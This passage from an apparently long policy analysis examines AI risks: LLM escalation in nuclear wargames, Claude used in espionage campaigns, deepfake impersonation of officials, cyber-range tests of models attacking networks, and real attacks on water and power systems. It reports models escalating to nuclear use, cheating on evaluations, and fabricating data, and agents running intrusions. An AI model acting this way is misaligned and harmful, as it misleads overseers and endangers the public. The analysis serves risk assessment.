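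Their criticism is convincing when applied to conflict between humans. Payne's tournament does not show that a real crisis has a 95 percent chance of turning nuclear. The criticism is much weaker as an objection to using these studies to assess AI advisers, because a government making that assessment needs to know how the models behave.

Panda and Reddie also suggest why models might escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts discuss how to back down or accept a defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials keep most of their doubts private. A model trained on public texts would have learned from the threats but not from the private doubts. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible rather than proven, and it does not explain why models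 that presumably learned from many of the same texts behaved so differently from each other. If it is right, it is a reason to worry about AI advice, because the bias would come from the training texts rather than the rules of a particular game.

Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to give language models the power to launch nuclear weapons. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and argues that simulations with models are useful only if researchers check them against how people reason. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, that seven crises are a small sample of possible ones, and that newer models may behave differently. Payne still thinks the subject is worth studying because models are starting to support human strategists, and a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another.

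Leo Keay thinks AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence institute RUSI, he describes running hundreds of simulations of American nuclear strategy, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war in a region, not when the state itself was about to fall. Nuclear use usually stayed limited and rarely brought a clear victory. Keay wants planners to use such simulations to explore many ways a crisis could unfold, not to predict which one will happen.

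This could help leaders by showing them ways out that they had not considered. It could also spread a mistake among strategists. If they read hundreds of simulated wars in which limited nuclear use stayed limited, they might come to believe that it would in reality, with no real case to correct them. Keay reports that exercises with human players supported the finding about when nuclear use begins. But Keay had supplied the model with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two sources were independent.

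### How to test AI advice

None of these studies measured how people respond to a model's advice. A leader might ignore a recommended threat, be alarmed by it, or give it too much weight because of automation bias.

As with warning crews, researchers could put teams of officials or officers through the same simulated crisis, randomly giving some teams an AI adviser and others none. They would record how far each team escalated and whether its list of choices included a nuclear option. A third group could get the same advice from a human, which would show whether teams were responding to the advice itself or to its coming from a machine.

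Such a test would need many more games than Payne's tournament. Suppose 20 percent of teams without AI crossed the nuclear threshold and 40 percent of teams with it did. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting even that large a difference, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group. According to the anonymous critique, the 2024 comparison involved 214 experts, enough for only about 43 teams of five. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with several models, with and without deadlines, and in more than one language, since each of these changed the results in at least one study.

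Payne has published the code for the tournament, which cost less than $30 to run by the critique's estimate. Anyone could repeat it with a penalty for civilian deaths, or with a rule that rewarded both sides for a settlement. If the models still used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the original scoring would no longer be a good explanation for their behaviour. If they stopped, researchers would need to ask which set of rules is closer to the instructions a real military gives its AI. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the finished systems because a model's behaviour may change once a military adds its own prompts, documents and tools.

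## Access to leaders' communications

Real leaders have to judge whether a message really came from the other side's leader, a problem these simulated crises left out. Spies have already used AI to read officials' mail, and impostors have used it to imitate ministers. AI could also help someone send a false order that a military would obey, but there is no public case of this happening.

### From reading to commanding

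An intruder who only wants to read messages does not need anyone's cooperation. They can try hundreds of accounts, fail at most of them and still learn a great deal from the few they get into.

Posing as an official can take less technical skill, because an impostor may not have to break into anything. But it is harder to get a result that matters, because someone has to believe the message and act on it. Each attempt also gives the recipient a chance to call the real official, and one suspicious recipient can warn the others.

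Several safeguards protect against false nuclear orders, and a perfect copy of a president's voice would not be enough to get past any of them. Governments keep the details of nuclear command secret, but the general principles are public. Orders travel through channels separate from ordinary telephones, email and messaging apps. The people who receive an order authenticate it, using a method agreed in advance to check that it comes from someone entitled to give it. Carrying out an order normally takes more than one person.

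These safeguards protect the order but not the decision to give it. If a forged call convinced a president that an attack was coming, the president's order would be genuine and pass every check.

Access to private messages gives an intruder much less power than access to a command channel would. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed imminent strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and accidentally added a journalist. The journalist could read the messages but could not have launched or redirected an aircraft by typing in the chat.

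### What AI-assisted spies have taken

The most detailed recent case is an espionage group, probably Russian, that used Claude until Anthropic disrupted its activity. In September 2026 Anthropic said the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental organisation. It also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations. Its WhatsApp targets included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials.

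Anthropic's count of targets includes organisations that appeared in the group's plans or early scouting as well as those it attacked. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which suggests more break-ins than Anthropic reported. The two Ukrainians had already left office, and Anthropic does not say what the group learned from them. It also does not report that the group reached a serving head of government or a military command channel.

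The group used AI at every stage, from finding targets to keeping access to accounts. Claude carried out parts of the intrusions and helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also reworked the group's software after defenders detected it. People still chose whom to spy on, directed the intrusions and refined the automated work when needed. For spying on leaders, sorting the stolen data may matter most, because few of the messages will be important.

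How much AI added is less clear. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. If the link is right, the group was already very capable. In late 2023 Midnight Blizzard got into the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders, with no public sign of help from a frontier model. AI therefore seems to have let the group work faster and against more targets, rather than given it a new ability. The gain looks larger for a lone activist who targeted European political parties, a case Otto also mentions. Anthropic says that a year earlier such a campaign would have required many skilled operators.

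An earlier case drew more attention because the AI appeared to do so much alone. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a victim's data for two to six hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

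Some outside security researchers doubted this account when it appeared. Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to check it, and they suspected that the company was exaggerating the AI's independence. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic inferred it partly from the speed and number of Claude's requests. Such a count gives thousands of routine steps more weight than one human decision about whom to spy on.

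Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, so the intruders had to check its results. Such errors make spying less efficient, but they could also be dangerous. An intelligence service that trusted a false summary of a rival's private messages might wrongly conclude that the rival was planning an attack.

Outsiders can check the September 2026 case more easily. Anthropic published technical traces of the Russian group's activity, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods in July. The attribution is still Anthropic's own judgement, and the Reuters report *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) called the campaign only "suspected Russia-linked". Anthropic's account leaves out spies whom it missed or who used other models, so AI may have helped to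 steal far more official mail than the public cases suggest.

### Impostors with borrowed voices and faces

In mid-June 2025 someone set up a Signal account in the name of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, and contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them, according to the State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The department warned its embassies on 3 July. It declined to give details publicly, so the public does not know how it discovered the impostor. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

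That spring, people had received calls and messages from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. Lee, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from Wiles's personal phone. Some people who were called heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated. The calls did not come from her number, so recipients had one way to notice the deception. Lee does not mention the impostor gaining anything.

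The most successful fake deceived a private person. In a case Singapore's police made public in May 2026, the victim joined what looked like a video meeting about the Strait of Hormuz with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, the country's president and several foreign officials. Someone posing as a lawyer then contacted the victim, who lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) (Beltran, 2026, *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*).

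Police later obtained footage of the call. Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists lips out of sync with the speech, distorted backgrounds, and sound that came from a single account throughout. The police took the mismatched lips as a sign that the videos were pre-recorded. So the scammers succeeded without a live imitation of Wong that could hold a conversation. Another minister who asked the fake Wong an unexpected question would probably have quickly noticed that something was wrong.

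In August, Tucker's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reported a warning from Admiral Frank Bradley, the commander of US special operations. InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his remarks, adds that his own headquarters had experienced AI pranks. It does not specify what the pranks involved or whether anyone fell for them.

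None of these cases shows an impostor changing a government's decision. But impersonations usually become public because someone notices them, so a list of known cases leaves out undiscovered deceptions and will make impostors look less successful than they are.

### Whether people can tell

Researchers have tested fake voices much more thoroughly than fake live video. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest listening study so far, used an online game in which players judged whether audio clips were real. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) asked people to mark the parts of a recording that they thought were synthetic. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested automated checks against real-time face swaps but did not measure whether human viewers could spot them.

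| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 1,768 | Right on 71.2% of fake voices and 64.1% of real ones |
| The same game in 2021 | 472 | Right on 72.9% of fake voices and 72.7% of real ones |
| A 2024 review of 56 papers, cited by Müller and Choong | 86,155 | Right 55.5% of the time across all media, and 62% for audio |
| Erscoi and Kinnunen | 47 | Worse than chance on fully synthetic speech |
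| *Not All Challenges Are Equal* | 6 | No test of human viewers |

Guessing would be right half the time, so people do only moderately better than chance. They did even worse on voices from commercial services, recognising 61.3 percent of them as fake. Müller and Choong's game presented difficult fakes more often than easy ones, which probably lowered the scores a little. But the players knew that about half the clips were fake, a warning that a minister answering the telephone would not have.

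*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people mistook a cloned voice for the person it imitated about 80 percent of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most studies use short clips without context. In a long conversation an impostor has more chances to make a mistake, but a familiar subject or an expected call might make the listener less suspicious.

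With error rates like those in Müller and Choong's game, a listener's suspicion is weak evidence. It multiplies the odds that a voice is fake by

0.712 / (1 − 0.641) ≈ 2.

If one call in a hundred were fake, a call that sounded fake would have only about a 2 percent chance of being one. Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5 percent of the time. If it erred equally often on real and fake voices, the chance would rise to about 15 percent for a call it flagged. Missile warnings have the same problem because real attacks are also rare, but an official who doubts a call can check it more easily, by ringing the supposed caller on a number already known to be theirs.

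People's lower score on real voices may matter as much as their failure to catch fakes. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech, though part of the drop since 2021 may come from a different choice of recordings. In a nuclear crisis, a leader might need to call a rival and explain that a missile launch was an accident, and the explanation would not help if the rival thought the call was fake.

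### A hoax call between nuclear powers

Perhaps the most dangerous known impersonation of this kind happened long before voice cloning. On 28 November 2008, two days after the attacks on Mumbai began, a caller posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with military action. Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, reported that presidential staff had bypassed the standard procedures because of the tension. Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert for about a day. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* reported that, according to Pakistani officials, the air force had also scrambled fighter jets.

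The same caller tried to reach US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but American officials ran their own checks and did not put the call through, according to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL. Rice later telephoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask about the threat to Pakistan.

India and Pakistan disagreed about what had happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) quotes Pakistan's information minister as saying the call came from "a verified official phone number" at the Indian foreign ministry. Mukherjee called it a hoax. According to Dawn, it was unclear whether the caller was a prankster, someone inside the Indian ministry or someone in Pakistan.

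Whoever made the 2008 call, one government's checks stopped it, while another government's staff skipped their checks because they were in a crisis. A better imitation would have made little difference to either result. AI lets many more people attempt such a call, and would help callers most where the recipient knows the official's voice well. But the danger still depends heavily on whether staff follow procedure.

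### False orders

The closest public case to a false military order made with AI is a deepfake video from March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It appeared on a Ukrainian news site and showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. His office disowned it immediately (Byman, Gao and colleagues, *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, 2023). The video reached soldiers through public media, not the chain of command, and Ukraine's forces kept fighting.

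Byman and colleagues expected states to use fake orders in later wars, though they thought such tactics would often fail. The public cases since then have mostly been propaganda. In June 2025, Russian Telegram channels spread an apparently AI-made recording of a Ukrainian commander, Andrii Biletskyi, accusing the authorities of avoiding payments to the families of dead soldiers (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1133*). Euronews' *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (2026) describes videos meant to weaken trust in Ukraine's central command. Neither report describes a fake order to troops. Byman and colleagues also feared that soldiers who had learned to distrust such material might ignore a real order.

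AI fakes seem to have been passed up a chain of command. In December 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* relayed a military analyst's account of an officer who had presented altered videos as proof of advances that never happened. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, discussed the case with the caveat "if the report is true". Its earlier *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) attributed altered footage to certain bloggers and units, with no sign of a standard practice across the Russian military.

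If the account is accurate, authentication would not have helped, because the officer really did command a regiment and was entitled to report to headquarters. Authentication confirms who sent a message but not whether it is true. The same applies to messages between governments. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister himself telephoned Western counterparts and falsely alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material.

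The absence of a public case is stronger evidence against large incidents than small ones. If a brigade had surrendered or attacked because of a forged order, thousands of people would know and someone would probably have talked. Governments could much more easily hide an attempt that officers caught, or a break-in to a command network where the intruder sent nothing. Nuclear forces are even more secretive, so outsiders know how their protections are supposed to work but have very little evidence of how well they work.

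### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence on espionage would come from the victims. If the governments whose mail the Russian group took confirmed the thefts and said how senior the account holders were, outsiders would no longer have to rely on one company's judgement. Investigators could also compare how many accounts the group accessed per month before and after it adopted AI. An increase would be a rough measure of how much AI helped, although the group could have hired more people in the same period.

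Governments could test how well their own offices handle impersonation. With the consent of the officials concerned, testers could place a mix of genuine calls, calls from human mimics and calls with cloned voices, and count how often staff verify the caller before acting. The test needs genuine calls because an office that rejected every caller would stop all the impostors but also block real calls in an emergency. Running some tests during a crisis exercise would show whether staff drop the checks under pressure, as they did in Islamabad.

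Military exercises could include forged orders in the same way, as long as they were kept well away from live weapons. Even if units rejected all of 100 forged orders, the true success rate for forgeries could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That risk might be tolerable for an order to move trucks, but a nuclear force would need far stronger evidence. The evidence would have to come from testing each safeguard separately and showing that no single failure could defeat them all.

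## Attacks on critical infrastructure

An attack on a power station or a waterworks can do physical damage if the attacker can reach the equipment, whereas a forged order does harm only if somebody obeys it. AI agents can now take over small, undefended networks in simulation without human help, and hackers have used AI-written software against American industrial equipment. No public case shows an AI taking control of a utility and keeping it.

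### Entry, disruption and lasting control

A utility's office network handles email, bills and customer records. It runs much the same software as other companies' office networks, so an intruder who has learned to break into one can apply most of that knowledge to the next.

To disrupt the equipment, an intruder also has to reach the industrial control systems, which utilities usually separate from the office network. Each plant has its own mix of machines of various ages and makers, and there is much less public information about them than about office software. But disruption doesn't take much precision. Axios reporter Sam Sabin points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026) that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service.

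Keeping control is even harder because the operators can disconnect the network, run the pumps by hand or shut the plant down. Many machines also have mechanical safety devices that work without a computer. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, technicians restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

An attacker could get round this problem by doing damage that takes months to repair. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, needed detailed knowledge of one plant.

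### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry it out. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to The Decoder. The AI agent starts with access to the network and then works on its own.

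Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete either range. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), it completed the corporate range in three of ten attempts but never finished the industrial one. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed both.

In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives results for the best American models. All results below come from runs with the same limit on how much text a model could process.

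| Model | Corporate network, 32 steps | Industrial control system, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 steps, never completed | No figure published with this result |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts, average of 22 steps | Never completed |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 | Never completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | Completed in 6 of 10 | Completed in 3 of 10 |
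| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Completed in 1 of 10, average of 17 steps | No figure published |
| Best American models in the July assessment | Completed in 6 of 10 and 7 of 10, average of 28.5 steps | No figure published |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. At 95 percent confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with any rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with any rate from about 26 to 88 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the two versions of Mythos Preview could have had the same true success rate on the corporate network. The rise in average steps from 16 to 22 to 28.5 is better evidence of progress, because the average includes the steps completed in failed attempts.

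An attacker who can keep trying could succeed even at the low end of the range. Five independent attempts at a 30 percent success rate would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, and five at 7 percent would give about a 30 percent chance. On a real network, though, a failed attempt could alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

The two ranges can also be compared by the reliability that each demands. If all the steps were equally difficult, the May version's chance of getting through a single one would be

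0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98 percent on the corporate network and 0.3^(1/7) ≈ 84 percent on the industrial one.

So a step on the industrial range seems harder, or at least bigger, though the actual steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them.

GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview both got stuck on the parts of Cooling Tower that involve ordinary office technology. Neither had much chance to attack the control system, so their failures don't show that models are worse at industrial systems than at office ones. The May version of Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in three of ten attempts, so its success rate on the industrial steps, once it reached them, must have been at least 30%.

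Neither range had active defenders. AISI adds that the ranges lacked the defensive software that companies often install, and that models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The designers also built in weaknesses that led from the start of the attack to the end, but a real network may have no such path. The tests included no plant staff who could disconnect a cable when the pumps began to behave oddly.

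These differences make the ranges easier to attack than a well-run power company's network, but perhaps not easier than that of the worst-protected small waterworks, which may have nobody watching its network at night. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks once it has access, and says nobody can be sure how it would do against strong defences.

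Test results are also uncertain because models can cheat. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut its testers overlooked can look better at attacking networks than it is, although an attacker would probably use a shortcut too.

As of late November, AISI's blog listed no newer results from the ranges, so the best evidence on later models comes from elsewhere. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own set of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average score of 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, the score rose only from 51 to 52 percent. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

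The evasion score may matter more than the perfect one. An intruder that had to avoid detection on five separate occasions, with a 52 percent chance each time, would stay unnoticed throughout in only about 4 percent of attacks. This is only an illustration, because evasion tasks in a test are not the same as moments of danger in a real break-in. But it suggests why a model could do extremely well on an undefended network and still struggle on one that people are monitoring.

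Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap held, an open-weight model as good as the first Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. Kimi K3 offers mixed evidence, since it completed the corporate range only three months after the first closed model did, but in one of ten attempts.

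Most attackers will be able to afford such attempts. AISI calculated that one full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested before Kimi K3. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost less than $500, but it got only about a third of the way through the corporate network on average.

### A model water plant and attacks on paper

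The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has tried AI on something closer to a real plant, a detailed model of a water treatment works that it runs for the US cybersecurity agency. Defenders re-create attacks on the model to test their protections. In summer 2025, the laboratory's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to re-create attacks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports their estimate that the AI let them reconstruct an attack in three hours instead of multiple weeks.

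If "multiple weeks" means two 40-hour working weeks, three hours would be about 27 times faster. But the researchers estimated the difference rather than timing a human team. They had also built software beforehand that gave Claude ready-made tools for acting on the network, and the three hours don't seem to include that work.

The exercise was meant to help defenders, who can re-create an attack, change a setting and immediately try again. The same speed would help an attacker with an equally good copy of the plant, but few attackers have one. An attacker would also have to get into the real plant, whereas the laboratory's staff gave Claude access. Claude Sonnet 4 is now several generations old, so newer models could probably do the work with less preparation.

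A larger test came in October 2026 from Frenos, a company that sells security for industrial systems. Its researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to plan attacks that would achieve set objectives. Sabin reports that three of the models produced successful plans in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent, and the best open-weight model from outside the United States in 36.2 percent.

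Chance explains little of this spread, because the researchers ran 2,520 attempts at complete plans, or about 252 per model if they divided them evenly. Oddly, an open-weight model did better than three frontier ones. Perhaps the frontier models refused more often, but Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders can't check.

Nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that looks complete on paper can fail at the first machine that someone has replaced or wired differently. Frenos also benefits commercially when utilities feel unsafe. But its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, said that the test used a fairly simple setup and that better tools might have raised the scores. The result is fair evidence that some models can work out how the parts of an industrial system fit together, which used to require scarce expertise.

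### What attackers have done with AI

The best-documented case is a break-in at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown intruder, who attacked several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, got into the utility's office network in January. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data.

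The intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. Claude identified on its own that one of the utility's servers was connected to its industrial systems, and treated that server as a valuable target. The attempt to break in through it failed, and Dragos, an industrial security company, found no sign that the intruder had reached the control systems.

The attack failed at the boundary between the office and plant networks, where a newcomer would be likely to have trouble. But without AI, a newcomer might never have found that boundary. Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, but make those systems more visible to intruders already in the office network. It also says that it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously in its real-world investigations. These modest claims are quite credible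 because Dragos could sell more protection if people thought the threat was greater.

American water systems suffered a much wider attack in the summer of 2026, during the war with Iran. In late July, hackers targeted the operating technology of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, state officials told NPR (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Sources told CBS News that the attacks affected at least a dozen states and had a suspected link to Iran-backed hackers (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*).

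On 19 August the NSA, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency jointly warned that hackers were using AI-generated software against a common make of industrial controller. They called this "an active threat" that could disrupt processes or damage equipment (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*).

In that warning, the agencies describe hackers scouting American installations and developing their abilities, but they don't show that AI-written software changed the pressure in any water system. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) does connect AI to the attacks on water systems, because the controller had played a key role in them. The experts Sabin interviewed thought that AI was cutting the time and expertise hackers need, but not changing how they get in. Attackers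 once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it.

Around the time the water attacks began, Iran-backed hackers also broke into a British power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown, according to a Telegraph report cited by Sabin. The wider power supply was unaffected. Markus Mueller, of the security company Nozomi Networks, had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

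A cyberattack on Poland during severe winter weather in December 2025 is a useful comparison because nobody has reported that AI played a part at the energy sites. Its targets included more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly 500,000 people. The attack disrupted communications at the sites but did not interrupt the supply of electricity or heat (Paganini, 2026, *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*).

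CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), from Poland's national cybersecurity team, revealed that the attackers had got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, where they stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and nobody lost heating. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that a language model was used to help write a data-wiping program from the same campaign, but the attackers used that program on a manufacturer.

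| Attack | Documented part of AI | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Did most of the technical work in the office network | None known |
| American water systems, summer 2026 | Wrote software that hackers used against a controller involved in the attacks | Pressure changes in some towns, precautionary boil-water notices, manual operation |
| British power plant, summer 2026 | None reported | Four-day shutdown, no effect on the wider supply |
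| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | None reported at the energy sites | Short outage at one plant, heating maintained |

In these four cases, the amount of work AI did was unrelated to the amount of damage. AI did the most in Monterrey, where there were no physical effects, while skilled attackers stopped a Polish turbine without any reported help from AI. AI therefore seems to let more people attempt attacks that a few groups could already carry out, more than it makes new kinds of attack possible.

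The table may understate AI's role, however. Researchers know how much Claude did in Monterrey because they recovered the intruder's files. Investigators who have only the victim's machines often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the software they find.

Outside the utility sector, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the break-in.

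None of the four attacks caused a catastrophe or gave the attackers lasting control. This supports RAND's view that access to physical systems is a real barrier, at least for an AI that needed to hold power stations for months. It is much less reassuring about a coup or an international crisis, when a few hours without water or electricity in one city might be enough to spread panic. The British and American cases show that attackers can already cause local disruptions.

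### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. The UK AI Security Institute tried this on its own research platform, and one frontier model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. Finding it cost under £150, and the whole exercise under £1,000. An attacker would have had to combine five separate steps to exploit the weakness, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

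Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a count by the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent had a fix. The ledger covers software in general, not just software used by utilities. An unfixed flaw is dangerous only if an attacker also finds it, but attackers with similar models will find some of the same flaws.

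A published fix also does nothing until the utility installs it. Many utilities are short of staff and money, and they cannot easily switch off a water system to update it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made in breaking into a system. A utility that closed the original hole but didn't undo what the intruder did after getting in might leave the next attacker with part of the work already done.

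Rushing to repair software flaws can itself cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that a cyberattack was responsible or that the outages were linked. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. A power company that installs fixes without testing them could cause a blackout.

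Outages like these could also raise the risk of war. If the same failures had come in the first days of a confrontation with Russia or China, officials might reasonably have suspected an attack, and some would have wanted to respond before engineers had finished investigating. AI could contribute to such a mistake even if it played no part in the outages, because everyone would know that it could have been used to cause them.

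Governments have moved slowly. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make American water utilities take basic security measures, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. More recently, federal cuts have reduced the help available to local utilities. In the autumn of 2026, the White House, AI companies and security organisations started programmes to lower the cost of protection. These may do a lot of good, but utilities that plan their spending years ahead will struggle to act on four to seven months' warning.

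Staff who can run the plant by hand give utilities a defence that does not depend on keeping up with AI, because they limit the harm from any intruder, however skilled. The Polish operators kept the heating on before anyone knew how the attackers had got in, which took investigators more than three months to work out. This protection would weaken if utilities cut staff and relied on automated control, or if employees stopped practising manual operation.

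### Tests with operators who fight back

The most useful experiment would put an AI agent into a full copy of a plant, with real controllers and trained operators trying to keep it running. Testers would record whether the agent reached the equipment, whether it interrupted the service, and how long the operators took to regain control. The time to regain control determines whether an attack causes a few hours of disruption or a catastrophe, but none of the public tests include it.

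AISI is already building ranges with active defences, and RAND also recommends testing against active defenders. Such tests would show whether the successes of 2026 depended on the absence of active defenders. Reporting the office and industrial steps separately would also help, because a model that failed early would then not be counted as harmless to machinery. More attempts are needed too. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow the plausible success rate to between about 21 and 40 percent, and a hundred full-length runs would cost about $8,500 at AISI's prices for Claude Opus 4.6.

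Uplift studies should include teams with no industrial experience, because newcomers seem to have the most to gain from AI, judging by the Monterrey case. If novices with AI regularly stopped the equipment but operators restarted it within an hour, governments could concentrate on keeping plants staffed and ready for manual operation. If an AI agent locked trained operators out for several days, or broke machines that take months to replace, access to physical systems would no longer be much of a barrier.

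Real attacks could also provide evidence. The agencies that investigated the American water attacks could publicly report whether AI-written software reached the controllers that failed, how many systems the hackers tried for each one they disrupted, and how long each utility operated manually. They could do so without naming the utilities or describing the weaknesses.

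## AI help with targeting and weapons software

In Monterrey, AI gave an intruder some of the industrial knowledge they lacked. Many armed groups lack analysts who can find people and equipment to target, and engineers who can write the software that makes a weapon hit them. AI can now do part of both jobs, and in public tests it does the analysts' work better than the engineers'. Several groups have used it to develop weapons, but there is no public evidence that any has put a working one into service.

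### Finding people

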